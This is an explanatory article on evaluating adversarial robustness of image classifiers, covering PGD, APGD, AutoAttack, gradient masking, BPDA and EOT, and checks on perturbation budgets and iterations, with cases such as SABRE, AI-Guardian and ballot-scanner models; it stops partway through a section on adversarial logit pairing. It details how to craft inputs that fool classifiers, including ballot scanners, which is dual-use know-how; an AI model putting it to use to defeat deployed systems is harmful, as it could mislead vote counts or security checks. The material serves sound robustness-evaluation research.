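# Sanity checks and indicators that an adversarial attack has failed to converge

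## What an attack searches for, and why its failure is ambiguous

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reprints the best-known example, in which faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are models or preprocessing steps meant to resist such inputs, and they usually test a defense by attacking it.

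A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that input, since anyone can run the model on the altered image and see the wrong label. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the limits, or one exists and the attack missed it. Sanity checks and indicators of attack failure are procedures for catching weak attacks, and they mostly examine the attack rather than the defense.

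### The attack as an optimization problem

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example for a natural input $x$ as an input $x'$ that the model misclassifies and that satisfies $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between the two inputs and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images, $\mathcal{D}$ is usually a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, is an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. $S(x)$ denotes the set of all valid images within the budget.

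A model is robust at $x$ if it gives the right label $y$ at every point of $S(x)$. Nobody can check every point, and random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a failure. The evaluator therefore searches for failures deliberately and reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This figure is an upper bound on the true robustness, because the inputs that the attack broke are certainly not robust and a better attack might break some of those that survived.

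The search also needs something to climb. "The label is wrong" is a yes-or-no condition and gives no direction of improvement, so the attacker picks a loss function $L$ that should be large when the model errs, and solves

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) placed this maximization inside training. The inner problem finds the allowed input with the highest loss, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that input. This defense is called adversarial training.

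The usual choice of $L$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is an imperfect stand-in for error. For example, a ten-class model might give the correct class probability 0.2 at one allowed input and spread the rest evenly, about 0.09 each. The model classifies this input correctly, and the cross-entropy is 1.61. At another allowed input, the correct class gets 0.4 and a single rival gets 0.6, so the model misclassifies the input, but the cross-entropy is only 0.92. An attacker who maximized cross-entropy perfectly over these two inputs would pick the correctly classified one and report a failure.

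The margin loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, avoids this. The $z_i$ are the logits, the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The loss is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one, so its global maximum is positive whenever an adversarial example exists, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss inconsistent when even its true optimum may not be adversarial, and they list this problem under five of the thirteen defenses they studied.

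### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Most evaluations use projected gradient descent (PGD) to solve the maximization. Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent on the loss. It is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's weights and gradients. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it works as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a starting point $x_0$, either the original image or a random point of $S(x)$.
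2. The attacker runs the model on the current point $x_t$, computes the loss and backpropagates to the input. This yields the gradient, one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with that value.
3. The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed step size $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Only the sign matters, because under the $\ell_\infty$ norm this is the direction of steepest ascent.
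4. The attacker projects the result back into $S(x)$, which here just means clipping each value to its permitted range.
5. After $N$ repetitions of steps 2 to 4 the attacker returns a point.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

A pixel value of 0.500 with a budget of 0.031 can range from 0.469 to 0.531. If its gradient stays positive, steps of 0.010 move the value to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The next step takes it to 0.540, which the projection cuts back to 0.531, and it stays there.

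In the plain version that Tramèr and colleagues describe, the attacker returns the final iterate, $x_N$. With a fixed step size, the iterates can jump back and forth across a narrow adversarial region, so the sixtieth may fool the model even though the hundredth does not. An attacker who checks only the hundredth then reports a failure despite the earlier success. Croce and Hein's automatic variant, APGD, keeps the point with the highest loss so far. Its step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the previous checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best point.

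The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step predecessor of PGD, computes $x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$. It is equivalent to running PGD from the original image with a single step that uses the whole budget. It requires one forward and one backward pass, and it would be optimal if the loss were linear across $S(x)$. The loss of a real network is not linear, and Mucsányi and colleagues note that FGSM in general does not reach even a local optimum. PGD finds better optima, but it is not guaranteed to reach the global maximum either.

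Black-box attacks don't use the target model's weights or gradients. Some query the model for its class scores and estimate the gradient from differences between nearby inputs. For a 200 by 200 color image, which has 120,000 pixel values, one estimate takes 120,001 queries if the attacker nudges each value once. Other attacks use only the predicted label and search along the decision boundary. Transfer attacks construct adversarial examples on a substitute model, to which the attacker has full access, and then try them on the target.

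Croce and Hein packaged both families into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

| Attack | Access | Configuration in AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | white-box | cross-entropy loss, 100 iterations, no random restarts |
| APGD-DLR | white-box | targeted DLR loss, 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| FAB | white-box | looks for a minimal change that crosses the decision boundary; 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
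| Square Attack | black-box | one run of 5,000 queries |

The set includes the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss because cross-entropy has a second defect. When a model is nearly certain of the right class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks toward zero, and finite-precision arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. A defender can cause this without changing any prediction by multiplying all logits by a large constant. DLR divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which cancels the constant.

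### Three ways to fail

Suppose the attacker has run PGD and the model still gives the right label at the returned point. There are three possible explanations.

The search may not have converged. The loss may still have been rising when the iterations ran out, or the step size may have been so badly chosen that the iterates never settled. In either case, more iterations or a better step size would have found the adversarial example.

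The search may have got stuck at a point where the label is right, although adversarial examples exist elsewhere in $S(x)$. A small move $v$ changes the loss by about $v \cdot \nabla L$, so a gradient method stops making progress at a stationary point, where no permitted $v$ makes this product positive, and extra iterations don't help. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes a point as stationary for projected gradient ascent if the gradient is zero, or if the point lies on the surface of the allowed ball and the gradient points outward along the normal there. For the $\ell_\infty$ box, this means that every pixel value with a nonzero gradient has already hit its limit in the uphill direction. A stationary point may be a saddle rather than a local maximum, in which case the loss rises in some direction that the first-order information does not reveal.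 The dynamics in the same paper need an explicit push along a direction of upward curvature to get past saddles.

Or no adversarial example exists in $S(x)$. Only this is robustness.

An evaluation counts all three kinds of failure as correctly classified inputs. Suppose an attack fails on 500 of 1,000 test images. If 300 of those images are truly robust, 150 searches got stuck and 50 didn't finish, the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 50 percent when the true figure is 30 percent. The reported figure doesn't distinguish the three cases. Certified defenses can prove that an input is robust, but Carlini and colleagues observe that current proof methods mostly suit networks designed for them, and that a proof covers only the particular inputs it was run on. For everything else, the evaluator has to judge robustness from how the search behaved.

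To see how often searches get stuck, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and let each run continue until the loss leveled off. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. This is good evidence about the networks they tested, which were ordinary or adversarially trained and had usable gradients. It does not carry over to a model whose gradients are broken, because 100,000 restarts on a perfectly flat loss surface would also return tightly clustered values.

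### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking is a common problem in which a model's gradients fail to point toward adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and colleagues stress that the attack then fails even though the space of adversarial perturbations has not shrunk. Weak adversarial training against FGSM can cause masking by producing a network whose gradient near each image points in a useless direction, which defeats FGSM but few other attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from how a defense is built, whether or not its designers intended it, and distinguished three kinds.

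Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, typically because the defense contains a step that has no derivative. Tramèr and colleagues give a minimal example in which the final logits of an undefended network are rounded to a very fine grid. Rounding hardly changes the network's predictions or its adversarial examples. But the rounded logits are constant except where they jump from one value to the next, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker can recover the slope by comparing outputs at points a small distance apart.

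Stochastic gradients arise when the defense makes random choices at test time. One ICLR 2018 defense rescaled each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame before classifying it. The gradient for one placement poorly predicts the gradient for the next, so an attack that bases each step on a single random draw moves in inconsistent directions.

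Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The PixelDefend defense, for example, first "purifies" the image by using a generative model to search near the input for a more probable image. Differentiating through this whole search amounts to backpropagating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up.

Athalye and colleagues also supplied the standard countermeasures. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles a layer $f^i$ that lacks a useful gradient by finding a smooth function $g$ with $g(x) \approx f^i(x)$. The attacker runs the real model forward, including $f^i$, but uses the derivative of $g$ for that layer in the backward pass. If the layer is a preprocessing step that returns nearly the image it received, as JPEG compression does, $g$ can be the identity function, and the attacker passes the gradient through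 unchanged. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The attacker should use $g$ only in the backward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack became far weaker or stopped working. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness. Before each step, the attacker draws several random transformations $t$ and follows the average of their gradients. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, $\nabla \mathbb{E}_{t}[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t}[\nabla f(t(x))]$. Against a defense that randomly switched off neurons, ten draws per step were enough.

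### The logic that the checks share

BPDA and EOT help an evaluator who already suspects that something is wrong. The suspicion itself usually comes from a comparison, and the comparisons rest on one elementary fact. If $A$ is a subset of $B$, then

$$\max_{x' \in A} L \;\leq\; \max_{x' \in B} L.$$

If the search is optimal, an attacker with strictly more options cannot do worse. A larger budget includes every input that a smaller one allows. An attacker allowed 200 iterations can stop after 100, or take just one step. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run a black-box attack. So when the attacker with more options breaks fewer inputs, the search was not optimal.

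A stronger attacker can always do at least as well as a weaker one, but particular algorithms need not follow this rule. PGD with small steps does not include FGSM as a special case, and no theorem forbids FGSM from succeeding where PGD fails. The comparison is still conclusive when that happens. If FGSM breaks an image that PGD could not break at the same budget, the FGSM result is an adversarial example in $S(x)$ that PGD missed, so robustness cannot explain PGD's failure on that image. The thermometer encoding defense showed a similar sign, because examples transferred from another model hurt it more than the white-box attack in its original evaluation did.

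Attacks should be compared image by image. Two attacks that each break half the test set look equally strong on average, but if they break different halves, the true robust accuracy is zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.

If an attack that should be stronger succeeds less often than a weaker one, its search was poor, but the evaluator needs other diagnostics to tell whether it was unfinished or stuck. Even when the stronger attack does succeed more often, the two searches may both have been poor, with the weaker attack's somewhat worse.

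### The 2018 survey

The checks gained much of their standing from a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, who examined papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against white-box attackers. They excluded two papers with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets and assumptions stated in each paper.

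Accuracy under attack fell to 0 percent for four of the seven defenses, and to 5 and 9 percent for two more. (Where a paper had combined its idea with adversarial training, these figures are for the idea alone.) The seventh, Defense-GAN, was only partially broken. It projects an image onto the outputs of a generative network before classifying it, and it kept 55 percent accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues could construct adversarial examples that a perfect projection would leave unchanged, but the imprecision of the actual projection hindered the attack. The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. Accuracy under attack was 47 percent for the method of Mądry and colleagues and 15 percent for the other, which was tested under a smaller budget.

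Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, and one of them proposed a detector whose creators said they had not meant it as a defense. The survey is still persuasive because the failures were so avoidable. The team that dropped neurons at random had tested only a single gradient step. The team that resized images at random had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT, which is such an attack, reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. In response, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning behaviors that point to masked gradients, most of them applications of the subset argument.

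Evaluations improved after that, but less than hoped. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 percent for 13 models. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined. Nearly all of the original papers had tested their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defense, a practice that was almost unknown in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and concluded that the problem was how researchers used existing tools.

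## Giving the attack a larger perturbation budget

An evaluator who doubts an attack can run it again on the same model and images with a larger perturbation budget. The search was poor if the success rate falls as the budget grows, or if it stays below 100 percent even when the attacker can turn the image into anything. Athalye and colleagues listed both outcomes as warning signs in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for them.

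### Why success cannot fall

Let $S_\epsilon(x)$ be the set of valid images within budget $\epsilon$ of $x$, and take two budgets with $\epsilon_1 \leq \epsilon_2$. An image at distance at most $\epsilon_1$ from $x$ is also at distance at most $\epsilon_2$, so

$$S_{\epsilon_1}(x) \subseteq S_{\epsilon_2}(x).$$

Any adversarial example $x'$ in the smaller set is also in the larger set, and the model still misclassifies it because the predicted label doesn't depend on the budget. If a perfect attacker can break an image at $\epsilon_1$, it can therefore also break it at $\epsilon_2$, so the true robust accuracy on a test set cannot rise as the budget grows.

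Let $r(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the model misclassifies. The robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of test images with $r(x) > \epsilon$, and raising $\epsilon$ can only remove images from that group. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to verify that attack success "strictly increases" with the budget, but this argument shows only that it should never decrease. If no image has an $r(x)$ between two budgets, even a perfect attack has the same success rate at both.

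The argument already applies at a budget of zero, where the attacker can only return the original input. Accuracy under attack should therefore never exceed accuracy without one. SABRE, a preprocessing defense published at a security conference in 2024, failed this test. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noted that the SABRE paper reported accuracy on a speech dataset of 83.57 percent with no attack, 91.21 percent under FGSM and 95.68 percent under 20 steps of PGD. With a later release of the SABRE code, PGD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100 percent. When Carlini reversed the sign of the step so that the attack moved against the gradient, accuracy fell to 4 percent.

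The proof assumes one fixed model, but some defenses take the budget as a setting. The second release of SABRE rounded pixels to 0 or 1 at the MNIST budget of 0.3, but to one decimal place at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A defense like this is a different model at each budget, so the evaluator has to keep that setting fixed when varying the attack's budget.

### Why a real attack can still do worse

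The theorem is about the best possible attack. A real attack with a larger budget does not search the smaller set first and then look further out. FGSM is the clearest case because it tests only one point per budget, where every pixel value has moved by the full $\epsilon$. If the loss rises along that direction and then falls, a larger budget can overshoot the peak. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a network trained with FGSM examples at 16/255. Its accuracy was 71.0 percent on clean images, 77.0 percent under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5 percent under FGSM at 16/255. PGD reduced it to 0 percent at both budgets.

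Iterative attacks are also sensitive to the budget. APGD's first step grows with the budget, so a larger budget changes the attack's path from the start and can lead it to a point where the gradient is useless.

A dip can also be noise. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019) describes 16 runs of the FGSM code in DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses. The success rate averaged 32.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that spread, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a ten-point dip between two budgets, each run once, would be weak evidence that the attack failed to converge.

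Comparing the results at different budgets image by image also helps. If the attack breaks an image at 4/255 but fails on it at 8/255, the second run missed an example that the first found. A few such misses are normal for an attack with random starting points, but many mean that something is wrong, even if average accuracy declines smoothly as the budget grows.

An evaluator can also carry successes forward, counting an image as broken at every budget above the one at which the attack first broke it. This is valid and gives a tighter upper bound on robustness, but the resulting curve cannot rise, however bad the attack is, so the evaluator should look at the raw results first. Carlini and colleagues suggest two efficient ways of drawing the curve that also prevent it from rising by construction, so neither can fail the monotonicity check. One is a binary search for the smallest budget that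 breaks each image, which assumes that success at one budget implies success at all larger ones. The other runs an attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example to each image, then sorts the images by distance and sweeps a threshold across them.

### What should happen at very large budgets

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1, $S_\epsilon(x)$ contains every valid image, so an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. The evaluation still uses the label "cat", so it counts the answer "truck" as an error. Accuracy must therefore reach 0 percent for any model that does not give every image the same label. Zero accuracy at this budget is not a flaw in the model, but an attack that fails to reach it is broken. A later set of six automatic indicators includes this check.

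The swap needs no gradients and no knowledge of the model, so it works equally well as a check on defenses that keep something secret. AI-Guardian, a defense from 2023, stamps a secret pattern on each input and permutes the class labels. Its paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 30 percent of the time at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2.0, twice the full pixel range. The reported results also failed the monotonicity check, since APGD succeeded on 20 percent of MNIST images at a budget of 0.75 but on fewer than 10 percent at 1.0. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) extracted the secrets by querying the model and reduced its accuracy to 0 percent at a budget of 0.25. The AI-Guardian paper also claimed that an attacker who replaces the central 90 percent of an image succeeds less than 15 percent of the time. Carlini calls this exceptionally unlikely but not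 impossible, because a model could in principle classify images by their borders, so an attack is guaranteed to succeed only if it can change the entire input freely.

A useful bound already applies at half the pixel range. Let $g$ be the uniform gray image with every value equal to 0.5. For any valid image $x$ and any pixel value $i$,

$$|x_i - 0.5| \leq 0.5,$$

so at a budget of 0.5 the attacker can turn every test image into $g$. The model gives $g$ some label $c$, which is wrong for every image whose true class is not $c$. With $K$ equally common classes, robust accuracy is therefore at most $1/K$, or 10 percent for ten classes. If the classes are not balanced, the limit is the share of the most common one.

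SABRE's reported accuracy at this budget was about 92.66 percent, which would be impossible even with only two classes. The error came from a bug in the evaluation code, which wrapped SABRE's preprocessing in BPDA, the substitution trick for layers without useful gradients. The preprocessing already had a useful gradient, and the wrapper replaced it with a much worse one. After Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5 percent with 7 iterations and to 0 percent with 100.

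Tramèr and colleagues found a similar violation in a defense that combines several independently trained classifiers. Its accuracy was nearly 40 percent at a budget of 0.5. The defense's paper had presented the quick drop in accuracy toward zero as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite because accuracy had not dropped far enough. They suspected that a numerically unstable computation in the code was the cause.

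The gray image is less useful for the $\ell_2$ norm. It lies within $0.5\sqrt{784} = 14$ of every MNIST digit, but Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different class is below 9. A claimed median robust distance above that is not credible.

They also write that accuracy should reach "random guessing" at high distortion, and elsewhere that it should reach 0 percent. These statements are compatible because they apply to different budgets. At 0.5 the attacker can turn every image gray, which guarantees only that accuracy falls to $1/K$. An all-black image of class $c$, for instance, can become no brighter than gray, and the model might answer $c$ for every image in between. At 1.0 the attacker can pick any image, so accuracy has to fall to 0. Accuracy can also fall below random guessing at smaller budgets, because an attacker who knows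 the model can do more than remove information from the image. A curve that stays at $1/K$ up to the full pixel range is therefore a sign that the attack failed.

### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw an accuracy-versus-budget curve, the evaluator fixes the model and the test images, runs the attack separately at each budget, and plots the robust accuracy. The curve should run from a budget of zero, which gives the clean accuracy, to the full pixel range. The number of steps times the step size has to increase with the budget, because PGD cannot move a pixel value further than this product. For example, 20 steps of 0.0015 can change a value by at most 0.03, so if the evaluator raised only the budget, the curve would be flat beyond 0.03.

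The figures below are invented. They show accuracy in percent under four different attacks on the same model with ten balanced classes.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4/255 | 71 | 75 | 78 | 82 |
| 8/255 | 48 | 55 | 69 | 70 |
| 16/255 | 17 | 63 | 64 | 41 |
| 32/255 | 2 | 66 | 62 | 9 |
| 64/255 | 0 | 41 | 62 | 0 |
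| 128/255 | 0 | 12 | 62 | 0 |
| 255/255 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0 |

Attack A gives a healthy curve. Attack B fails the monotonicity check between 8/255 and 32/255. At 128/255, just above half the range, its accuracy of 12 percent also exceeds the gray-image limit of 10 percent. The curve for attack C never rises, but it levels off at 62 percent, which is too high for a converged attack at the two largest budgets.

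Attack D passes every check but overstates the robust accuracy at 8/255 by at least 22 points, since attack A found adversarial examples that D missed. A curve that reaches zero is therefore weak evidence of a good attack. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) reports that accuracy fell to about 0 percent at a budget of 0.08 for all the models it compared, and concludes that gradient masking was absent or had very little effect. The result rules out a complete failure of the attack, but it is little evidence that the attack works well at the smaller budgets where people usually compare defenses, because a search that succeeds easily at 0.08 may still miss rarer adversarial examples at 0.03.

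Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that causes an error. Such an attack should always succeed on 100 percent of images, so its success rate can't be used to measure the model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead. If an attack needed distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20 on five images, the median is 0.03, but the 0.20 raises the mean to 0.062. The same distances also give the model's accuracy under this attack at every budget. At a budget of 0.04, the model still classifies two of the five images correctly, an accuracy of 40 percent. An evaluator who wants a success rate can count every distance above a threshold as a failure, provided they report the threshold next to the result.

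### Ballot scanners: masking without a defense

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) encountered both warning signs in ordinary classifiers. US election tabulators scan paper ballots and decide whether the voter filled in each bubble. Mahmood and colleagues studied whether a malicious printer could add faint noise to blank bubbles so that a machine-learning classifier would read them as marked. They trained six undefended models on 40-by-50-pixel scans: a linear support vector machine (SVM), three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins). One grayscale training set, Gray-B, contains 42,679 clearly blank or filled bubbles. The other, Gray-C, adds 423,703 artificial marks close to the border between the two classes.

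For each model they took 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly, and ran APGD at six budgets. They did this once with cross-entropy (CE) and once with a modified DLR loss. These are the robust accuracies, in percent, for five of the models trained on Gray-C:

| Model | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CE | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
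| ResNet-20 | modified DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | CE | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16 | modified DLR | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | CE | 100 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| SimpleCNN | modified DLR | 100 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | CE | 24.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | modified DLR | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SVM | CE | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |
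| SVM | modified DLR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |

With cross-entropy, accuracy on ResNet-20 nearly quadrupled as the budget grew, and accuracy on VGG-16 rose from zero to 45.3 percent. The ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B stayed at 100 percent up to the full pixel range, so its curve passes the monotonicity check but fails the unbounded check by the largest possible margin. Carrying successes forward from smaller budgets would have made the VGG-16 curve look healthy. It would have left ResNet-20 with a flat line at 16.8 percent or a little lower, although the true value is zero.

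The SVM and SimpleCNN rows both stay at 50 percent for long stretches, but for different reasons. At 4/255 the attack on the SVM had turned all the blank bubbles into marks but none of the marks into blanks, because the second change is harder on this model. The two losses agree, and accuracy drops to zero at 64/255. On SimpleCNN, accuracy under cross-entropy stayed at 50 percent up to the full range, while the modified loss brought it to zero at 32/255. The Twins row is a real example of a flaw that both checks miss. Its cross-entropy curve falls to zero and stays there, but at 4/255 it overstates the robust accuracy by 23 points.

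To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps at a budget of 0.031 on the SVM, SimpleCNN and ResNet-20, and recorded when every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. For the models trained on Gray-B, the first gradient was zero for all 1,000 bubbles on ResNet-20, for all 500 marks but no blanks on SimpleCNN, and for no bubbles on the SVM. For SimpleCNN trained on Gray-C, it was zero for 498 of the 500 marks and no blanks. This fits the accuracy of about 50 percent, because the attack could alter the blanks but almost none of the marks.

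The zeros came from the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $\tilde{y} - y$, where $\tilde{y}$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for the other. For one marked image, the ResNet-20 logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The probability of the wrong class is then

$$\frac{e^{-48.582}}{e^{49.218} + e^{-48.582}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-43},$$

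which is below the smallest normal 32-bit number, about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. The computation returned probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, so $\tilde{y} - y$ was zero, and backpropagation carried the zero to every pixel. For a similar-looking image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059, the probability was about $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ and the gradient survived. A gradient that small still has a sign for PGD to follow, but a gradient of zero does not.

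By default, PyTorch also runs convolutions in a less precise number format on NVIDIA chips. Mahmood and colleagues think this can make zero gradients more frequent, but they occur without it too. Random starting points don't reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can be zero again at later steps.

Changing the loss fixed the attack. The denominator of the DLR loss needs a third logit, which a two-class model lacks, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, the margin loss. Its gradients with respect to the two logits are always −1 and +1, however confident the model is. With this loss, accuracy never rose as the budget grew on any of the six models, and it reached zero on all of them when the budget covered the full range.

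The explanation is convincing for SimpleCNN, but some of the ResNet-20 results don't fit it neatly. On the Gray-B version, FGSM with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 0 percent at the full range, while PGD and APGD found no adversarial examples. FGSM should not be able to move an image whose first gradient is zero, and Mahmood and colleagues leave this unexplained. It is also unclear why the rise on the Gray-C version was so large. Accuracy under PGD stayed at 16.6 percent at every budget there, close to the 17.9 percent of bubbles with a zero first gradient, so the climb to 64 percent was specific to APGD. Its larger first steps may have moved images into regions where the model was so confident that the gradient vanished, though nobody has tested this.

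As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, all earlier cases of gradient masking involved defenses. Here ordinary training was enough to cause it, so the budget check is worth running on undefended baselines as well.

The same study shows that accuracy can rise with the budget for reasons other than masking. When Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned 500 altered blank bubbles, ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 96.2 percent at 16/255 to 99.6 percent at 32/255, even with the repaired loss. The attack had worked on the digital images and did not account for the printer, the scanner or the denoising network that cleaned up the scans. The attack was weak in the printed setting, as the check suggests, but better gradients through the classifier alone would not have fixed it.

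### Models that may reject an input

Some defenses can reject an input, for example when a detector flags it as adversarial. The evaluator then has to define a successful attack before reading any curve. Evaluators commonly count an attack as successful only if the model accepts the input and mislabels it. The nested-set proof still works under this rule, as long as the detector's threshold is the same at every budget.

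A real attack that ignores the detector can easily produce a rising curve, though. Suppose that at 4/255 it fools the classifier on 60 of 100 images and the detector rejects 10 of those, which leaves 50 successes. At 16/255 it fools the classifier on all 100, but the changes are so conspicuous that the detector rejects 80, which leaves 20. The attack is poor, as the check indicates, and the remedy is to include the detector in the attack's objective.

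The unbounded check also still works, because the attacker can submit a natural image of another class, and a usable detector accepts most natural images. The gray-image bound does not carry over, because the detector may reject the gray image. If the evaluator counts that rejection as a success for the model, accuracy at a budget of 0.5 may be well above $1/K$. The bound holds again if the evaluator counts rejection of an altered input as a success for the attacker, which might suit a system that has to give an answer.

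A defense can make every such curve look good by rejecting nearly every input. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which here shows how much accuracy on clean inputs the model loses as the rejection threshold becomes stricter.

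## Giving the attack more iterations and restarts

An evaluator can also keep the perturbation budget fixed and run the attack for more iterations, from more starting points, or with a different step size. None of these changes enlarges $S(x)$, so they cannot create new adversarial examples. If the modified attack succeeds on more images, the original attack missed adversarial examples and overestimated robust accuracy.

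### Iteration curves and the doubling test

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of iterations, for at least a few inputs, and adding iterations until the curve levels off. The evaluator checks the model's prediction after every PGD step and records the first step at which it is wrong. The robust accuracy after $t$ steps is the share of test images the model has not yet misclassified. If the curve looks wrong, plotting the loss at each step for a single image helps to find the cause. The loss should rise at most steps. If it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help.

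The doubling test is a version that takes less compute. The evaluator runs the attack for $N$ iterations and again for $2N$, and compares the results. If 100 iterations leave 480 of 1,000 images unbroken and 200 iterations leave 430, the attack had not converged at 100, and the evaluator should try 400. With a constant step size and the same starting points, the first half of the long run repeats the short run, so the extra steps account for all 50 additional broken images. With fresh random starts, or a step-size schedule that depends on the total number of iterations, the two runs follow different paths, and their results may differ slightly in either direction.

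When doubling breaks more images, the result is strictly not a false alarm, because each newly broken image comes with an adversarial example that the short run missed. A passed test is weaker evidence, because a curve that is flat between 100 and 200 iterations may still fall later, and a stuck search gives a flat curve from the start.

The evaluation of the adversarial logit pairing defense stopped too early. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced the defense in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) and claimed the best accuracy to date against both white-box and black-box attacks. It adds a penalty to adversarial training that pushes the logits for an image and its adversarial version closer together. On ImageNet, they reported 27.9 percent accuracy against targeted attacks at a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5 percent for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.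 In a targeted attack, the attacker must make the model predict a specific wrong class.

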